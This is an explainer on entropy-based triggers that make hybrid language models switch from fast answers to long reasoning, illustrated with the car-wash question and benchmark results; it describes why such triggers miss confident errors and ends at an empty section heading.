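# Entropy triggers for re-thinking in language models, and why they miss confident errors

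## What are token entropy and speculative re-thinking?

Speculative re-thinking is a way of running a language model that can answer either at once or after a long stretch of written reasoning. The model starts with a quick answer, and a monitor switches it to long reasoning if that attempt looks uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is token entropy, which is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one next word and grows as the probability spreads over more words. A rule that starts the re-thinking once token entropy passes a threshold is called an entropy trigger. Its main appeal is that it saves computation by using long reasoning only for questions where the model seems uncertain. But a model gets some questions wrong while its token entropy stays low, and the trigger misses those errors.

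### A confident wrong answer

One such question, which spread across social media in February 2026, was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash your car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. The company Opper AI later put the question to 53 models several times each, and only five consistently answered correctly.

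Li and colleagues also measured how sure the models are. They gave seven open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) six phrasings of the question, with the distance set at 100 metres. Without letting the models write anything, they added the word "Final:" after the question and measured the probabilities of WALK and DRIVE as the next word. Six of the seven models preferred WALK in every phrasing. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, averaged +4.7 on the natural logarithm of the odds for WALK over DRIVE. This is about 110 to 1, or probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 if one counts only these two words. The newer Qwen3.5-27B scored +2.2, or 0.9 against 0.1, and Qwen3-14B scored +12.0, or more than 160,000 to 1.

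The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred DRIVE by about 11 to 1. So the one model that got the question right was less sure of its answer than four of the six that got it wrong. A monitor that ranked the seven by doubt would send the correct model back to think again before it reached the worst offenders. (Real triggers use a separate threshold for each model, so the comparison is a loose one.)

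These models can probably supply the missing fact. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 1,145 questions that hide an impossible premise behind irrelevant numbers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The benchmark kept questions on which a model had already failed, so this figure is a poor guide to everyday use. When Wu and colleagues probed some of the failures without the distracting task, the models could often supply the relevant common sense.

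Writing out its reasoning before answering can help a model use the fact. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the bare question twenty times, and every answer was wrong. A prompt that made the model spell out the situation and the task before concluding raised the score to 85%. But one question cannot show whether the model reasoned better or just became more inclined to recommend driving, and Li and colleagues have some evidence for the second explanation. They paired each question with a near-copy in which the hidden requirement no longer applies, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. Only one of twelve comparisons, covering three prompting methods and four models, showed a reliable improvement in telling the two versions apart. A slower second attempt is therefore worth having for some of these errors, but it needs a trigger.

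### How a model generates text

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prefix is the user's prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. The model uses the prefix to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the prefix is "So long and thanks for", and the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The software picks one token from this probability distribution and adds it to the prefix, and the model then computes a new distribution for the next token.

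Sampling and greedy decoding are two common ways to pick a token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick "that" about one time in twelve. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would pick "all" every time, even though the model gave it less than half the probability.

Each token joins the prefix, so the model predicts later tokens partly from any early mistake. Once the model has written that one should walk, the most likely next sentences are those that usually follow such advice. The Gemini and DeepSeek answers that Wu and colleagues reproduce recommend walking and then list reasons for it.

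### Token entropy

Entropy as a measure of uncertainty comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. For a set of options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The surprise of an option with probability p is −log p, which is zero for a certain event and large for a rare one. Entropy is the average surprise over all options, with each weighted by its probability. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Three cases show the scale, and the last column, explained below, gives the same values divided by log 20.

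| Probabilities | Working | Entropy (nats) | Divided by log 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.99 × 0.01005 + 0.01 × 4.605 | 0.056 | 0.019 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 | 0.325 | 0.109 |
| four options at 0.25 | 4 × 0.25 × 1.386 | 1.386 | 0.463 |

The top row roughly corresponds to Qwen3-8B on the car wash, and the middle row to Qwen3.5-27B. Most of the entropy in the top row comes from the unlikely option, which has a probability of 0.01 but contributes 0.046 of the 0.056 nats. If that 0.01 were spread evenly over ten tokens instead of one, the total would rise to about 0.079. So 0.056 is the lowest possible entropy when the favourite has a probability of 0.99. *Cliff Tokens* (2026), a study of the single tokens at which mathematical reasoning goes wrong, uses this value as its threshold for near-certainty.

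Token entropy applies the formula to the distribution over the next token. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, stress that it is a property of the distribution, not of the sampled token. In the middle row of the table, a sampler will pick the less likely token one time in ten. The surprise is 2.303 for that token and 0.105 for the more likely one, but the token entropy is 0.325 whichever is picked.

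Most positions in a model's reasoning have low entropy. Wang and colleagues collected over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B's work on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% were above 0.672. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats, so the model was more certain than a coin toss at roughly four positions in five. The low-entropy tokens were mainly word endings, fragments of code and pieces of formulas, while the high-entropy ones tended to be words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", where the reasoning can branch.

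A monitor often sees only part of the distribution, for instance the 20 most probable tokens. It can then compute a normalised entropy by rescaling the top k probabilities to sum to one, computing their entropy, and dividing by log k, the highest entropy that k options can have. The result runs from 0, when one token has all the probability, to 1, when all k are equally likely. With k = 20, a normalised value of 0.1 corresponds to 0.30 nats, and four equally likely tokens score less than half of the maximum, so a threshold stated in one unit cannot be used in the other without conversion.

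Neither formula takes into account whether the answer is correct. If Qwen3-8B swapped its probabilities and gave DRIVE 0.99 and WALK 0.01, its answer would go from wrong to right, but its entropy would stay the same. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) explains that the model's own predictions define entropy, while an external set of valid answers defines correctness. It also lists numerous studies in which the two are correlated. For example, reasoning with falling entropy more often ends in a right answer. This correlation is empirical and can fail on any given question. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cautions that low entropy may reflect sound convergence or premature commitment to a wrong path, and that high entropy may reflect useful exploration or confusion.

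*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that a monitor built around the model's own entropy cannot react to a token the model is confident about, whether or not that token is right. The monitor it criticizes tracks log p + H, the difference between a token's expected surprise and its actual surprise. For a near-certain token, both terms are close to zero, so their sum is too. This monitor raised an alarm 42% of the time on artificial token streams that imitated a model stuck in a confident loop, and 63% of the time on healthy streams. The streams were a sanity check designed to isolate the mechanism, so the percentages do not carry over to real use, but the near-zero sum for confident tokens does. A monitor may still raise an alarm during a confidently wrong answer because of another, less certain token, but that alarm has little to do with the error.

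### Reasoning traces and thinking modes

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while it works towards its answer. Each token depends on the text before it, so later steps can use earlier results, which is much of the reason long traces help on hard problems. This dependence also makes long traces slow, because the model has to generate each token before it can generate the next. Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning* that traces often run to tens of thousands of tokens and take minutes to generate.

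Hybrid models can answer directly in fast mode or write a long reasoning trace first in thinking mode. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for switching between the two modes and describes several kinds of control. Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 have an on/off switch, OpenAI's gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS accepts a maximum number of reasoning tokens.

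Leaving thinking mode on all the time wastes many tokens. On MATH500, a set of 500 school mathematics problems, Ning and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B used 9,100 tokens per problem in thinking mode and 1,700 in fast mode. It scored slightly lower in thinking mode, 85.0% against 86.8%. Other models depend on their traces far more. Averaged over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and code, Seed-OSS-36B scored 51.5% in thinking mode, using 13,500 tokens, and 27.0% in fast mode, using 915. A fixed setting therefore wastes tokens on some questions or lowers accuracy on others, and the practical problem is to tell which questions need the trace.

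### Three ways to choose a mode

The simplest method is to prompt the model to decide how much to think. Ning and colleagues instructed Qwen3.5 to assess each problem, then keep its thinking block empty or brief if the problem was simple and reason step by step if it was complex. Commercial systems work similarly. Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking* describes Claude models as deciding whether and how much to think, within an effort level the developer can set. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, at the default effort level, high, Claude almost always thinks, while at lower levels it may skip thinking on simpler problems.

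Routing moves the decision to a separate step before the model starts to answer. A router estimates how difficult the question is and sends it to one mode or the other. The router may be a small classifier or the same model in a different role. Ning and colleagues, for example, had the model first rate the problem in fast mode, using at most 256 tokens.

In speculative re-thinking, a model starts answering in fast mode and switches to thinking mode only if a trigger function fires on the text generated so far. After switching, the model either continues from the partial text or starts again. The trigger function may look for words of hesitation such as "wait" or "hmm", or it may measure token entropy.

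Token use depends on how often the trigger fires. Suppose the system finishes the fast attempt on every question, then starts afresh in thinking mode on a share s of them. Its average token use is that of a fast attempt plus s times that of a thinking attempt. With the MATH500 figures for Qwen3.5-9B, this is less than always thinking as long as s is below 1 − 1,700/9,100, or about 81%. The true break-even point is likely lower, because the questions that set off the trigger tend to have long traces.

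The car wash question is difficult for all three methods. It is a short question about an everyday errand, so a router would probably rate it as easy, and a model told to think only about complex problems would be unlikely to start thinking. Speculative re-thinking can use the model's first attempt, but Qwen3-8B's attempt shows no doubt about WALK. Even when a trigger fires, the answer improves only if the entropy rose because of the error, the model can still take another approach, and the new reasoning leads to a different answer. Ning and colleagues report failures of their own entropy trigger on confident but incorrect first answers.

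### The contrast with speculative decoding

Speculative decoding has a similar name to speculative re-thinking, but its purpose is to make a large model faster, and its standard form is not meant to improve accuracy. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them in parallel, which takes less time than generating them one by one. *Entropy-Aware Speculative Decoding Toward Improved LLM Reasoning* (Su, Zhang and He, 2025) describes the usual acceptance rule. The software divides the target model's probability for the proposed token by the draft model's probability, and accepts the token if a random number between 0 and 1 does not exceed the ratio. If the token is rejected, the target model supplies a replacement.

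Suppose a draft model gives WALK a probability of 0.9 and DRIVE 0.1, while the target model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The ratio of target to draft probability is 1.1 for WALK, so a proposal of WALK always passes. The ratio for DRIVE is 0.1, so a proposal of DRIVE passes one time in ten. Since the draft model proposes DRIVE only one time in ten, DRIVE gets through in about one case in a hundred, which matches the target model's own rate. The check tests whether the target model would have written the token, so the target model's confident errors pass without delay.

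If each drafted token is accepted with probability α, independently of the others, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − α), however many tokens the small model drafts. At α = 0.8 the limit is a factor of five, and the draft model's own running time keeps the actual speed-up below that. Fu and colleagues measured a peak speed-up of 1.4 in practice, which they raised to 2.1 by having the small model draft whole reasoning steps as well.

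Su and colleagues combine speculative decoding with entropy by finding positions where both models have high entropy and share at least four of their five most probable tokens. The method then excludes the draft model's token and has the target model choose another. It scored higher than the target model alone on most of their benchmarks, so entropy can evidently mark some places where a different token does better. But the method replaces a single token rather than starting a longer trace, and it acts only when both models are uncertain, so it would not replace WALK if both predicted it as confidently as Qwen3-8B does.

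## How do entropy triggers decide when to re-think?

An entropy trigger makes a model re-think based on a stream of entropy readings. Its designer chooses what to measure, how high the reading must be to fire the trigger, where in the text it may fire, and what the model does next. The last choice also determines how much of its earlier text the model can undo, which matters when the trigger misses a confident error and fires only later, on a less certain token.

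### A complete trigger

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes GUARD, a method that measures the entropy of one token at a time. It triggers when the entropy exceeds the 0.9 quantile of the trace's readings so far, the value that 90% of them lie below. It can trigger only on the first token after a paragraph break, where the model begins a new step. The model then writes three 200-token continuations from the same prefix: the greedy continuation, one that begins with "Wait," and one that begins with "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest mean entropy.

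```
history = empty list
while the answer is unfinished and budget remains:
    token, h = next candidate token, entropy at this position
    late = less than 20% of the budget remains

    if late and token is "Wait":
        append the end-of-thinking marker
        continue

    if not late
       and the text so far ends in a paragraph break
       and h > 0.9 quantile of history:
        A = 200 greedy tokens from here
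        B = "Wait," and 200 tokens
        C = "Let me reconsider:" and 200 tokens
        append whichever has the lowest mean entropy
        continue

    append token
    add h to history
```

The budget in the experiments was 10,000 tokens, so the trigger was off for the last 2,000. Zhu and colleagues added the special rule for "Wait" because wrong traces tended to run on. In their sample, wrong traces had a median of 14 paragraphs and correct ones had 9. (The published listing also appends the old candidate token after the chosen branch. This looks like a slip, and the version above leaves it out.)

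GUARD never deletes text from the prefix. If the error is in the second paragraph and the trigger fires at the fifth, all three branches start from text that contains the error. The model can then recover only by explicitly correcting the error in the text it generates next.

GUARD can fire on a confident trace because its threshold is relative. However confident the model is, about one token in ten lies above the 0.9 quantile of its own entropy readings, so some paragraph opening will probably qualify. If nearly all the readings so far are below 0.01 nats, a reading of 0.05 could be enough. But that paragraph opening may be unrelated to the error.

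The rule for choosing a branch may then favor the original approach even when it is wrong. Suppose the greedy branch continues with the wrong approach at a mean entropy of 0.2 nats, while the "Let me reconsider:" branch reopens the question at 0.5. GUARD keeps the greedy branch. The reconsidering branch could also win, since its entropy may fall quickly if it finds a clean solution, and GUARD did raise average accuracy in the group's own tests. Still, a method that uses entropy both to detect errors and to choose the correction can miss a confident error at either step.

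### How much text a trigger can take back

Some methods delete text before trying again. Li, Callanan and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning*, start from beam search, which keeps several partial solutions, called beams, and extends them in parallel. With four beams and four continuations for each, ordinary beam search writes 16 candidates at every step and keeps the best four. Entropy-Gated Branching saves work by branching only where a beam is uncertain:

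1. The model writes the next step of each beam, and the program records the entropy at every token.
2. If no token passes the threshold, that step is the beam's only candidate.
3. If one does, the program goes back to the first such token, deletes it and everything after it, and has the model write four continuations from that point.
4. The program removes duplicates. A process reward model, which is a separate model trained to score steps of reasoning, then ranks the candidates, and the best four become the new beams.

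With one uncertain beam out of four, this gives seven candidates instead of 16. Li, Callanan and colleagues report running times 31% to 75% shorter than beam search. The main text is a better guide for reproducing the method than the pseudocode in the appendix, which leaves out the deletion in step 3 and checks the entropy only once per step.

The deletion starts at the first uncertain token, so a confident error just before the entropy spike survives in all four continuations. An error just after the spike may disappear because the model rewrites that stretch. The reward model can also reject a beam that contains a confident error if another beam avoided it, but in that case the reward model detects the error without using entropy.

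*Think Twice Before You Write* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a finished answer, using a method called HN-decode. After the model writes a whole solution, the program finds the tokens with the highest entropy, cuts the text just before each of them, and puts the fragments in a pool. It then draws a fragment, has the model add the most probable next token, and lets the model complete the solution as usual. Llama 3.1 8B went from 84.2% to 99.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. But the search checks finished solutions for correctness and reports how many attempts it took to succeed. The 99.6% therefore shows that the model could nearly always reach a right answer by restarting at an uncertain token, but not that it could identify that answer without an answer key.

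*MixReasoning* goes back a fixed distance. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *MixReasoning*, switch a single model between concise and detailed reasoning with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they trained on short solutions. At full strength the adapter makes the model concise, and at low strength the model reasons at length as before. The program works as follows:

1. The model starts in thinking mode.
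2. After every token, the program computes a confidence score and averages it over the last 16 tokens.
3. When the average rises above an upper threshold, the program turns the adapter up and the model becomes concise.
4. When the average falls below a lower threshold, the program turns the adapter down, deletes the last 16 tokens, and has the model write on from there in thinking mode.
5. At least 16 tokens must pass between one switch and the next.

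Each rollback removes sixteen tokens, or roughly a dozen words. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,900 tokens per problem under this scheme, so that is around 0.2% of a typical trace. Unlike Entropy-Gated Branching, this scheme can delete confident tokens, because it removes the whole window regardless of each token's entropy. But an error more than a line or so back stays in the prefix.

The first version of *MixReasoning* used token entropy, and a later one replaced it with the confidence score. For the k most probable tokens, the score is

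c = −(1/k) Σ log pᵢ

Like entropy, this score is an average of surprises, but all k tokens count equally. It rises with certainty, because when one token has most of the probability, the others have tiny probabilities and therefore large surprises. With k = 2, an even split scores 0.69, a split of 0.9 to 0.1 scores 1.20, and a split of 0.99 to 0.01 scores 2.31. Like entropy, the score doesn't depend on which token is right.

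Lu and colleagues compared the two signals on Qwen3-8B. On AIME 2024, the model scored 67.3% with the confidence score, 64.2% with entropy, and 64.7% without any switching. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gap between the signals is about one problem per run. The controller also used fewer tokens with the confidence score on all three benchmarks they tried. That is better evidence than the accuracy gap that the score suits this controller, but it doesn't show that the score finds more errors.

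Ning and colleagues compare switching methods, one of which is to restart from the question. Restarting deletes the whole attempt, including any confident error in it. This is the most thorough remedy, but it takes the most computation, and the model may confidently make the same mistake again.

A few methods change what the model reads back instead of what it has written. Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers called an embedding. *Thinking in Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method for models that handle images as well as text. While entropy is below a threshold, the model reads back the embedding of the token it picked, as usual. Above the threshold, it reads back an average of the candidate tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, which keeps several options open. This would do little for Qwen3-8B on the car wash question even if something forced the switch, because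 an average of 99% WALK and 1% DRIVE is almost identical to WALK's embedding.

### One token, a window or a whole passage

A single token's entropy goes up whenever there are several ways to phrase the same thing, which makes it a noisy guide to the reasoning. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, found that high readings often fell on punctuation and formulas. Words such as "but" and "however", on the other hand, could have very low entropy even where they marked an important turn. They therefore average the entropy over a window of w consecutive tokens, starting at position t:

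H̄(t, w) = (Hₜ + Hₜ₊₁ + … + Hₜ₊w₋₁) / w

Suppose one trace has a single token at 2.0 nats and another has eight tokens in a row at 0.8 nats, both with tokens at zero on either side. The table gives the highest window entropy in each trace.

| Window size | One token at 2.0 | Eight tokens at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.7, a single-token trigger fires on both traces. A trigger with a window of four or eight tokens fires only on the trace with sustained uncertainty, and one with a window of 16 fires on neither.

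Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real traces. They scored each window size by F1, which is high only when most of the right tokens are flagged and few wrong ones are. Windows of 4 to 8 tokens scored best. Single tokens were too sensitive to wording, and windows of 16 to 32 diluted the signal with low-entropy tokens. The 16-token window in *MixReasoning* falls in the range that scored poorly, although the two methods are meant to detect different things.

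The targets in that test were "reasoning-critical" tokens, such as "assume" and "conclude", where the model begins a new line of thought. Finding these is a different task from finding errors, so the result is not evidence that a window of 4 to 8 tokens catches more mistakes. ARES uses its trigger during training, not when answering users. As the model practises on problems, ARES starts extra attempts wherever the window entropy passes a threshold. This threshold is the 95th percentile of token entropy in each attempt, averaged over the batch.

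For confident errors, averaging cannot help. A mean is never higher than its highest term, so a window passes a threshold only if at least one token in it would have passed alone. A window can cut false alarms, but it adds no alarm that a single-token trigger with the same threshold would have missed. It could catch more errors only indirectly, if the drop in false alarms let the designer lower the threshold. (An average also takes time to build up, which matters if the model commits to an approach quickly.)

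### Fixed and relative thresholds

The simplest threshold is a fixed number. In *Partial Reasoning in Language Models*, Da Luz, Brandão and colleagues (2026) present PREGU, a method that stops the model at the first token whose entropy reaches 3.0 bits. PREGU then searches for a better continuation by slightly changing the embedding of the next token. Entropy is measured in bits when it is computed with base-2 logarithms, so an even choice between two options has an entropy of one bit, or 0.693 nats.

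A threshold of 3.0 bits is very high. An even split between WALK and DRIVE has an entropy of only 1 bit, and a distribution needs at least eight options to reach 3. Such a trigger therefore doesn't fire when a model is split between two answers, but does fire where the next sentence could begin in many ways. This fits the data from da Luz and colleagues, in which "For", "Given" and "Since" were among the tokens with the highest average entropy. They call the threshold a sensitive setting because a poor choice can break up the reasoning too early or make the method rarely fire.

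Li, Callanan and colleagues tested a range of thresholds from 0 to 4 bits. At 0 the method branches at every step, like beam search. They also ran the model with branching switched off, in which case it samples whole answers and takes a vote. Their results on MATH-500 include these two models:

| Threshold (bits) | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always branch) | 82.4% | 45.8% |
| 0.5 | 69.0% | 42.6% |
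| 1.5 | 82.7% | 40.0% |
| 3.0 | 84.9% | 38.8% |
| branching off | 78.4% | 42.8% |

They describe broad safe zones in which selective branching beats both extremes. Qwen3-8B has one between 1.5 and 4 bits, but the small Llama model has none on this benchmark, since every threshold between the extremes scored below both. They also conclude that the best threshold depends mostly on the model family and less on the task, which would make tuning easier. Qwen3-8B's entropy on the two answer words of the car wash question was about 0.08 bits, roughly a sixth of the lowest non-zero threshold they tried.

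A fixed threshold chosen for one set of problems may also work poorly on another. Zhu and colleagues tested a rival method, DTS, at a threshold of 2.5, the value its developers had used on AIME problems. On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 58.1% with DTS and 78.9% with plain decoding. Because the test was run by a competitor and DTS differs from plain decoding in more than its threshold, the result suggests a problem with fixed thresholds but doesn't measure its size.

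GUARD's quantile avoids the problem of scale because it sets the threshold relative to each trace. The choice of quantile still matters, since raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 lowered average accuracy by five points in one of the group's tests. A relative threshold also discards information about how uncertain a trace is overall. A trace that is uncertain throughout and one that is confident throughout both have a top tenth, so the trigger can't detect that the first probably needs more help.

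### Limits on where a trigger may fire

Without some restriction, a trigger could fire every few tokens and keep the model from finishing a line of reasoning. GUARD prevents this by triggering only at paragraph openings, but a spike in the middle of a paragraph then has no effect unless the uncertainty lasts until the next one. PREGU requires a minimum amount of text before the trigger is active, so that the model has some context to work with, and stops each trace at most once. If that stop comes at a harmless choice of wording, PREGU can't stop the trace again at a later mistake.

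Methods that switch back and forth between modes need a way to avoid switching too often. *MixReasoning* uses two thresholds, with the upper one two points above the lower, so that small fluctuations around one value don't repeatedly change the mode. *SwiReasoning* (2025), which also alternates between ordinary tokens and blended embeddings, requires the model to spend a minimum time in ordinary text before uncertainty can trigger a return to blending. *Thinking in Uncertainty* adds a limit on the total number of switches, because the model might otherwise keep changing modes after its reasoning has largely settled.

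### Stopping when entropy settles

Entropy can also be used to end a long trace once more thinking seems pointless. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating how sure the model would be if it had to answer now. After each paragraph of the trace, the program appends the marker that ends the thinking block and measures the entropy of the next token. This takes about as much compute as generating one extra token. The method resembles the "Final:" test that Li, Zhang and colleagues ran on the car wash question.

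The program then tracks how much this reading, E, moves from one paragraph to the next. It keeps a running mean M and a running variance V, both starting at zero:

M ← (1 − α)M + αE

V ← (1 − α)V + α(E − M)²

The constant α sets how quickly old readings lose influence, and 0.2 worked well for most problems. After n paragraphs, the program divides V by 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ to correct for V starting at zero. It ends the thinking if the result is below a threshold.

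The justification is empirical. Wang, McInerney and colleagues also sampled 128 answers after each paragraph and used the share that were correct to estimate the success probability, the chance that a fresh continuation from that point reaches the correct answer. This probability tended to level off at about the same time as E, often early in the trace. Stopping there saved 12% to 22% of the tokens on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 without reducing accuracy. Entropy inside the trace was much noisier and had no clear relation to success.

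But a success probability can level off at zero as well as at one, and the rule checks only whether E has stopped changing. If E has the same value, c, after every paragraph, the formulas reduce to a corrected variance of c²(1 − α)ⁿ⁺¹, which shrinks by a fifth with each paragraph. Take an illustrative stopping threshold of 0.001. If the model would answer WALK with probability 0.99 each time, c is 0.056 and the thinking ends after five paragraphs. If it were evenly split between WALK and DRIVE, c would be 0.693 and the thinking would end after 27. So when E is steady, the rule stops the thinking sooner if the model is confident, whether its answer is right or wrong.

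This also removes the later text in which the model might have changed its mind. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, any loss of accuracy was too small to detect, so late changes from wrong to right must be rare there, or about as common as changes from right to wrong. There is less reason to expect the same on questions that models get confidently wrong.

In *Think Just Enough*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) use the level of entropy instead of changes in it. The model writes a first attempt of up to 8,192 tokens, and the program averages the entropy over all of them. If the mean is below a threshold, the program keeps the answer. Otherwise, the model refines it for up to three more rounds. The threshold is the average entropy of correct first attempts, and they say five to ten examples are enough to estimate it. If those entropies are spread evenly around their average, about half of the correct attempts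 will be above it and get extra rounds they did not need.

The more serious failure is a wrong attempt below the threshold. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, correct attempts averaged 0.475 bits and wrong ones averaged 0.580, with a standard deviation of 0.199 among the wrong ones. If the wrong attempts follow a bell curve, about 30% fall below the threshold. Sharma and Chopra report that 88% of the answers below it were right, but the sample is only 30 problems, and seven right answers out of eight would give 88%. On AIME 2024, the same model had no wrong answers below the threshold. How well the method works also depends heavily on the model. For Llama 3.3 70B on a set of graduate-level science questions, correct and wrong attempts averaged 0.242 and 0.255 bits, which are too close for any threshold to be useful.

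### What access the methods need

Most of these methods need token probabilities, but not for every possible token. Sharma and Chopra used the 20 most probable tokens at each position. When they cut this to five, the separation between right and wrong answers fell only slightly, from 0.600 standard deviations to 0.574. The average entropy of correct answers from GPT-OSS-20B also fell, from 0.884 bits to 0.685, so a threshold set with one number of tokens is wrong for another.

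A rule that accepts or rejects a finished answer only needs to read probabilities. GUARD and Entropy-Gated Branching must also be able to interrupt the model, edit its text and have it continue from there. *MixReasoning* needs the weights, because it changes the strength of an adapter during generation. PREGU and the methods that blend embeddings also need access to the model's internals. In practice, *MixReasoning*, PREGU and the embedding methods are for people who run an open-weight model themselves.

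Commercial interfaces differ in which probabilities they return. He and colleagues ran HN-decode on GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface, and Sharma and Chopra obtained the top 20 probabilities for a Qwen3 model from a hosted service. Both are older models as of late 2026, and their successors may not offer the same access. A developer who plans to use a trigger needs to check the specific model's documentation for whether it returns probabilities, and whether these cover the reasoning trace or only the final answer.

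When an interface returns only text, a second model can supply the entropy measurements. Wang, McInerney and colleagues passed the visible reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a local four-billion-parameter model and measured that model's entropy after the end-of-thinking marker. They did the same for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor. This method requires the provider to show the reasoning trace, and a summary may not be enough. It also measures how sure the small model is after reading the large model's reasoning, rather than how sure the large model is, and a persuasive wrong argument could make both confident.

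The table sets out the main methods by the four choices.

| Method | What it measures | Threshold | Where it may fire | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | Entropy of one token | 0.9 quantile of the trace so far | First token of a paragraph, except in the last fifth of the budget | Three branches of 200 tokens; the lowest mean entropy wins; no deletion |
| Entropy-Gated Branching | Entropy of one token | Fixed, tuned for each model family | Any token | Deletes from that token onwards; four branches; a reward model ranks them |
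| MixReasoning | Mean confidence over the last 16 tokens | Two fixed values | At least 16 tokens after the last switch | Deletes 16 tokens and continues in thinking mode |
| ARES (in training) | Mean entropy over a short window | 95th percentile, averaged over a batch | Any token | Starts extra attempts from that point |
| PREGU | Entropy of one token | Fixed at 3.0 bits | Once per trace, after a minimum length | Keeps the text and searches for a better continuation |
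| HN-decode | Entropy of every token in a finished answer | Rank: the highest readings | After the whole answer | Cuts before an uncertain token and completes the answer again |
| EAT | Entropy just after an inserted end-of-thinking marker | Variance of the readings below a fixed value | After each paragraph | Ends the thinking and answers |
| Think Just Enough | Mean entropy of a whole attempt | Average for correct attempts | After the first attempt | Accepts the answer if below, continues if above |

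## What happened when an entropy trigger was tested on hard problems?

HRBench, Ning and colleagues' comparison of switching methods, includes a test of an entropy trigger on competition mathematics. The trigger fired on all 30 problems, including the 16 the model could already solve in fast mode. With re-thinking, the model solved three more problems but used more tokens than it would have with thinking mode on from the start.

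### The rule and the benchmarks

Ning and colleagues ran six hybrid models, from Qwen3.5-2B with 2 billion parameters to Kimi-K2.5 with 1.1 trillion. Two of the five benchmarks are in mathematics: MATH500 and the 30 problems of AIME 2025. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science, and LiveCodeBench and Codeforces are sets of programming problems. The appendix describes the trigger as a two-pass method:

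1. The model writes a complete answer in fast mode, and the program records the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at every position.
2. The program computes the normalised entropy of each token.
3. The trigger fires if at least 3 tokens, or more than 5% of all tokens in the answer, are above a threshold.
4. If it fires, the program throws the answer away and the model answers again in thinking mode. The reported token count includes both passes.

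Ning and colleagues used held-out validation problems to set the threshold at 0.10 for the Qwen3.5 models, 0.08 for gpt-oss and 0.06 for Seed-OSS, whose fast-mode distributions tend to be tighter. These thresholds are low, equivalent to about 0.30, 0.24 and 0.18 nats. A 0.9 to 0.1 split between two tokens counts as uncertain for Qwen3.5, and a 0.95 to 0.05 split is enough for Seed-OSS.

### Results on AIME 2025

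These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B without any extra training. The number of problems solved follows from the percentages.

| Method | Solved (of 30) | Score | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode | 16 | 53.3% | 12,800 |
| Always thinking | 21 | 70.0% | 23,100 |
| Entropy trigger | 19 | 63.3% | 32,700 |
| Keyword trigger | 18 | 60.0% | 32,200 |
| Router | 22 | 73.3% | 22,400 |
| Prompt-guided | 24 | 80.0% | 20,200 |

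In fast mode, the model skips the thinking block but still writes out a worked solution, which runs to 12,800 tokens on these problems. The keyword trigger makes the model re-think when its fast answer contains any of 55 phrases, such as "wait", "perhaps" or "let me check". Ning and colleagues also rebuilt *MixReasoning* as a two-pass method without its 16-token rollback, and it scored the same 63.3%.

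The entropy trigger used 19,900 more tokens per problem than fast mode, or about 600,000 more over the whole set, and solved three more problems. It therefore used roughly 200,000 extra tokens for each additional right answer. Always thinking used about 62,000, and the prompt that let the model choose its own depth used about 28,000.

Another useful baseline is to ignore entropy and send a random 60% of the problems to thinking mode after the fast attempt. The expected score would be 53.3 + 0.6 × 16.7, or 63.3%, the same as the trigger's, and this would use about 26,700 tokens per problem instead of the trigger's 32,700.

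The AIME scores don't establish that the trigger beat fast mode, or that always thinking beat the trigger, because 30 problems is a small sample. By itself, a score of 19 out of 30 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 78%. Comparing methods on the same problems removes some of that uncertainty, but a net gain of three is still weak evidence. In the best case, re-thinking corrected three answers and spoiled none. Even that would happen one time in eight if each changed answer were equally likely to be corrected or spoiled.

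### Why the trigger fired on every problem

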